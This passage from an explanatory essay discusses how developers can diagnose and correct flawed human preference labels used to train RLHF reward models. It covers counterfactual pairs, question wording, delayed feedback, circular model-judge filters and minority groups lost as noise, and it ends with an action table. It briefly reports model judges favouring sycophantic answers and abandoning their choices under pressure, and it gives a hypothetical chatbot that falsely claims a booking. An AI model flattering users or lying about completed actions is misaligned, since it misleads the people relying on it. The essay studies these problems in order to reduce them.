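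To reduce this, the team took pairs from existing training data in which neither answer had the feature, and GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it. The team then trained the reward model further on the new pairs, with the original choice still marked as better. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1 points).

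For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. If the developer wants the reward models to match people's choices, this made them worse. But a reward model that matched those choices perfectly would be flawed if people's liking for flattery is an impulse they would disown.

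Raters did not compare the answers in the added pairs. The team assumed that adding the feature could only make a rejected answer worse, an assumption that is safe for empty jargon but less safe for a numbered list. A developer could avoid it by showing raters the same answer with and without the feature and using their choices as labels.

### Asking a different question

These methods all work on existing labels, but developers can also change how they collect labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note that a training algorithm assumes people judge in a particular way. If people judge differently, the developer can change the algorithm or try to change how people answer.

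Their participants compared short routes in a computer game about a delivery vehicle. Everyone learned that each move lost a point, each coin earned a point, and reaching the destination earned 50. Suppose one route makes three moves and collects two coins, scoring −1, but leads away from the destination. Another makes three moves straight toward the destination and scores −3. The first route has the better score so far, but the second shows better decisions. An algorithm built on the assumption that people compare points will misinterpret the choices of anyone who compares the quality of the decisions instead.

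The team tried three ways of getting people to judge as the algorithm assumed:

- **Changing the interface.** The screen displayed either the points each route had earned or how far it fell short of the best possible play. People's choices moved toward whichever number they saw.
- **Training the participants.** People learned to calculate one of the two numbers and practised using it. This worked in the same game. In a new game it worked only for counting points, probably because judging decisions took more effort and people were tired.
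- **Changing the question.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly but significantly toward counting points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

These groups were small, with about 40 people each for the interface, ten for the training and nine for the question. Answers that fit the assumption better also didn't always produce a better reward model. People trained to count points did so more reliably, yet the algorithm learned less from their choices than from those of untrained people. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly encouraged a different one. Developers should therefore test the effect of rewording a question.

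The difference between the two ways of judging matters little for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, but more for an assistant that carries out long tasks, where a rater may see only part of the work. A rater who watches an assistant read documentation for an hour could mark it down for producing nothing or up for preparing well.

### Asking once the outcome is known

Developers can also wait to collect feedback until users have seen the outcome. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot falsely claimed to have booked a ticket. Suppose 90% of users approve of the false claim at the time and 20% approve of an honest admission that it hadn't. If the developer asks again after the travel date, approval of the false claim might fall to 5%, while approval of the honest answer might rise because those users had time to book elsewhere. The later ratings would correctly rank the honest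 answer higher without anyone having to detect the lie.

Outcomes can mislead people too. If 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, most of the patients will later think the advice to have it was good, even if a safer treatment would have suited them better, and the ten who died won't give feedback. Delayed feedback is most useful when the result depends mainly on what the chatbot did rather than on luck, as with a booking or a piece of code.

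Waiting is also slow, and many users won't answer a second time. The developer could show raters a simulated outcome instead, but the labels would depend on the simulation's accuracy. A model that wrongly predicts that every booking will succeed would also predict that customers will be happy.

### When shaping the answer distorts it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express a preference, not the preference itself. They can say this with some confidence because they taught participants the scoring, so they knew what participants were supposed to want. No one has that knowledge about a rater comparing two chatbot responses. If changing the question changes raters' answers, the new question may have helped them express the same preference more clearly, or it may have replaced their preference with the developer's.

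Whether to keep a label often depends on what the developer hired the rater to do. Telling raters to ignore tone and pick the answer with fewer errors is sensible if the developer wants to know which answer is more accurate. Telling them that good answers never flatter is also fine if the developer wants them to apply company policy, but it ruins the data if the developer wants to know whether people like flattery. Liu and colleagues' definition of "slightly better" causes a similar problem, because a rater who follows it reports a guess about the population instead of their own view.

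A developer can measure the instruction's effect by giving a random half of the raters the question without it. For example, 60% of them might pick the flattering answer, compared with 20% of those who read the instruction. The developer may have good reasons to train on the labels from raters who read the instruction. But reporting that four in five people dislike flattery would be misleading, because the instruction accounts for the 40-point difference between the groups.

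It would also help to tell raters what the developer plans to conclude from their choice and ask whether that is true of them. A rater who picked the blunter review because the instructions required it can then say she would have preferred the gentler one. However, people may answer differently once they know the purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it better norms. Labels given for that reason are good evidence of how people think a system should behave but poor evidence of what they would choose for themselves.

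### Circular filters

If a developer drops every label that the current reward model contradicts, the next reward model will match the remaining labels better whether or not the dropped ones were mistakes. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a public reward model trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons and found that it scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of them. Dropping those pairs would remove about 42,000 human judgments and make the reward model appear to agree with people perfectly.

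Using a different model as the judge is only a partial solution. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo assess the pairs, and it tended to disagree with the same human labels as the reward model, even though the two were trained separately. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with people both before and after learning from this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times.

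Those labels may have been mistakes that both models detected, or the models may share a standard of helpfulness that differs from people's. Revel and colleagues favour the second explanation, though they also find that ambiguous comparisons account for part of the disagreement. The models would agree with each other under either explanation, so their agreement doesn't show which is correct.

Direct evidence suggests that using model judges to filter labels would make flattery worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two other commercial models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A filter based on such a judge would tend to remove the labels of raters who resisted flattery. Model judges also change their choices easily when challenged. Wu had thirteen of them choose between two answers, then told them that the other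 answer was much better and to reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time.

Yeh and Li's comparison has a milder form of the same weakness, since reward models chose which labels to remove and another reward model scored the results. The score could rise because the labels improved or because both sets of models give high scores to the same things. To find out, a developer could mix 100 dropped labels with 100 kept ones and have people who don't know which is which judge all 200 pairs again. If they disagree with 45 of the dropped labels and 15 of the kept ones, the filter is finding real problems. If they disagree with about 35 of each, it is only removing opinions that differ from the models' scores.

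### When a minority looks like noise

Suppose 800 raters belong to a majority group and 200 to a minority. On some question, 90% of the majority prefer answer A and 90% of the minority prefer answer B. A gets 740 labels and B gets 260, so the reward model scores A higher. The developer then removes the labels that the reward model contradicts.

| | Labels before filtering | Labels removed | Share removed |
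|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Minority group | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The data now contains 740 labels for A and none for B. Twenty raters from the minority remain, but they are the ones who agreed with the majority, so the data looks as if the two groups never differed. A developer who checked only the number of labels removed by the filter would see a 26% loss, which is unremarkable for noisy data.

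Asking the same people again can distinguish disagreement from error. If the 260 labels for B were slips by people who usually pick A, only about 26% of those people would pick B a second time, the same share as in the first round. If the labels reflect settled views, most of those people would pick B again. A repeat rate of 85%, say, would rule out carelessness, but not a shared misunderstanding of the question or a false belief. A developer who finds a settled disagreement can keep the labels in their original proportions, or train a reward model that accounts for who is asking.

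Even if the developer can't repeat anything, they can compare removal rates between groups. The gap between 10% and 90% would be obvious, but only if the dataset includes information about the raters. A minority that nobody thought to record, such as people who have had the operation in question, is harder to protect. To find them, the developer would have to ask raters open-ended questions about why they chose as they did.

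### From diagnosis to action

The table matches each diagnosis to an action. A model's disagreement with a label is a reason to recheck the label, but never enough reason to drop it. Asking people again costs money, so a developer with a limited budget should start with pairs where a few changed labels would reverse the result and where a mistake would matter to users. The developer can leave a wrong label about a greeting uncorrected with little harm, but should probably fix one about surgery.

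| Diagnosis | How the developer can tell | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference on the question the developer meant to ask | The choice survives repetition, rewording and any relevant corrections | Keep at full weight |
| A weak or mixed preference | The rater leans the same way most of the time, such as 75% of repeats | Keep as a soft label, such as 0.75 |
| Two answers the rater finds equally good | The rater says so when "no opinion" is also available | Keep as a tie |
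| Real disagreement between people | Each group repeats its own choice | Keep all the labels in proportion, and record the groups |
| Occasional random mistakes | Errors on factual checks differ between raters and favour neither answer | Downweight the less reliable raters |
| No opinion | The rater says so, or repeated choices are close to a coin flip | Drop |
| A failure of the rating process | The rater always picks the same side, or approves obviously failed answers | Drop, and fix the interface |
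| A wish to hurt or degrade someone | The rater's stated reasons, checked under a published rule | Drop |
| A choice based on a false or missing fact | The rater switches after a correction more often than raters who saw none | Ask again with the correction, and drop the original comparison |
| A choice that depends on equivalent wordings | Random groups choose differently under the two wordings | Ask again under both, and downweight the pair until one answer wins under each |
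| An impulse the person disowns | The person says they don't want the system to learn from it | Ask what they would prefer instead, and drop the original label |
| An answer to a different question | Interviews, or groups that differ on only one kind of answer | Ask again with a clearer question |
| A sound label from which the reward model learns the wrong lesson | The reward model favours a feature that people ignore when quality is equal | Keep, and add pairs that separate the feature from quality |
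| Disagreement with a model, and nothing else | No human check has found a problem | Keep for now, and ask new raters |
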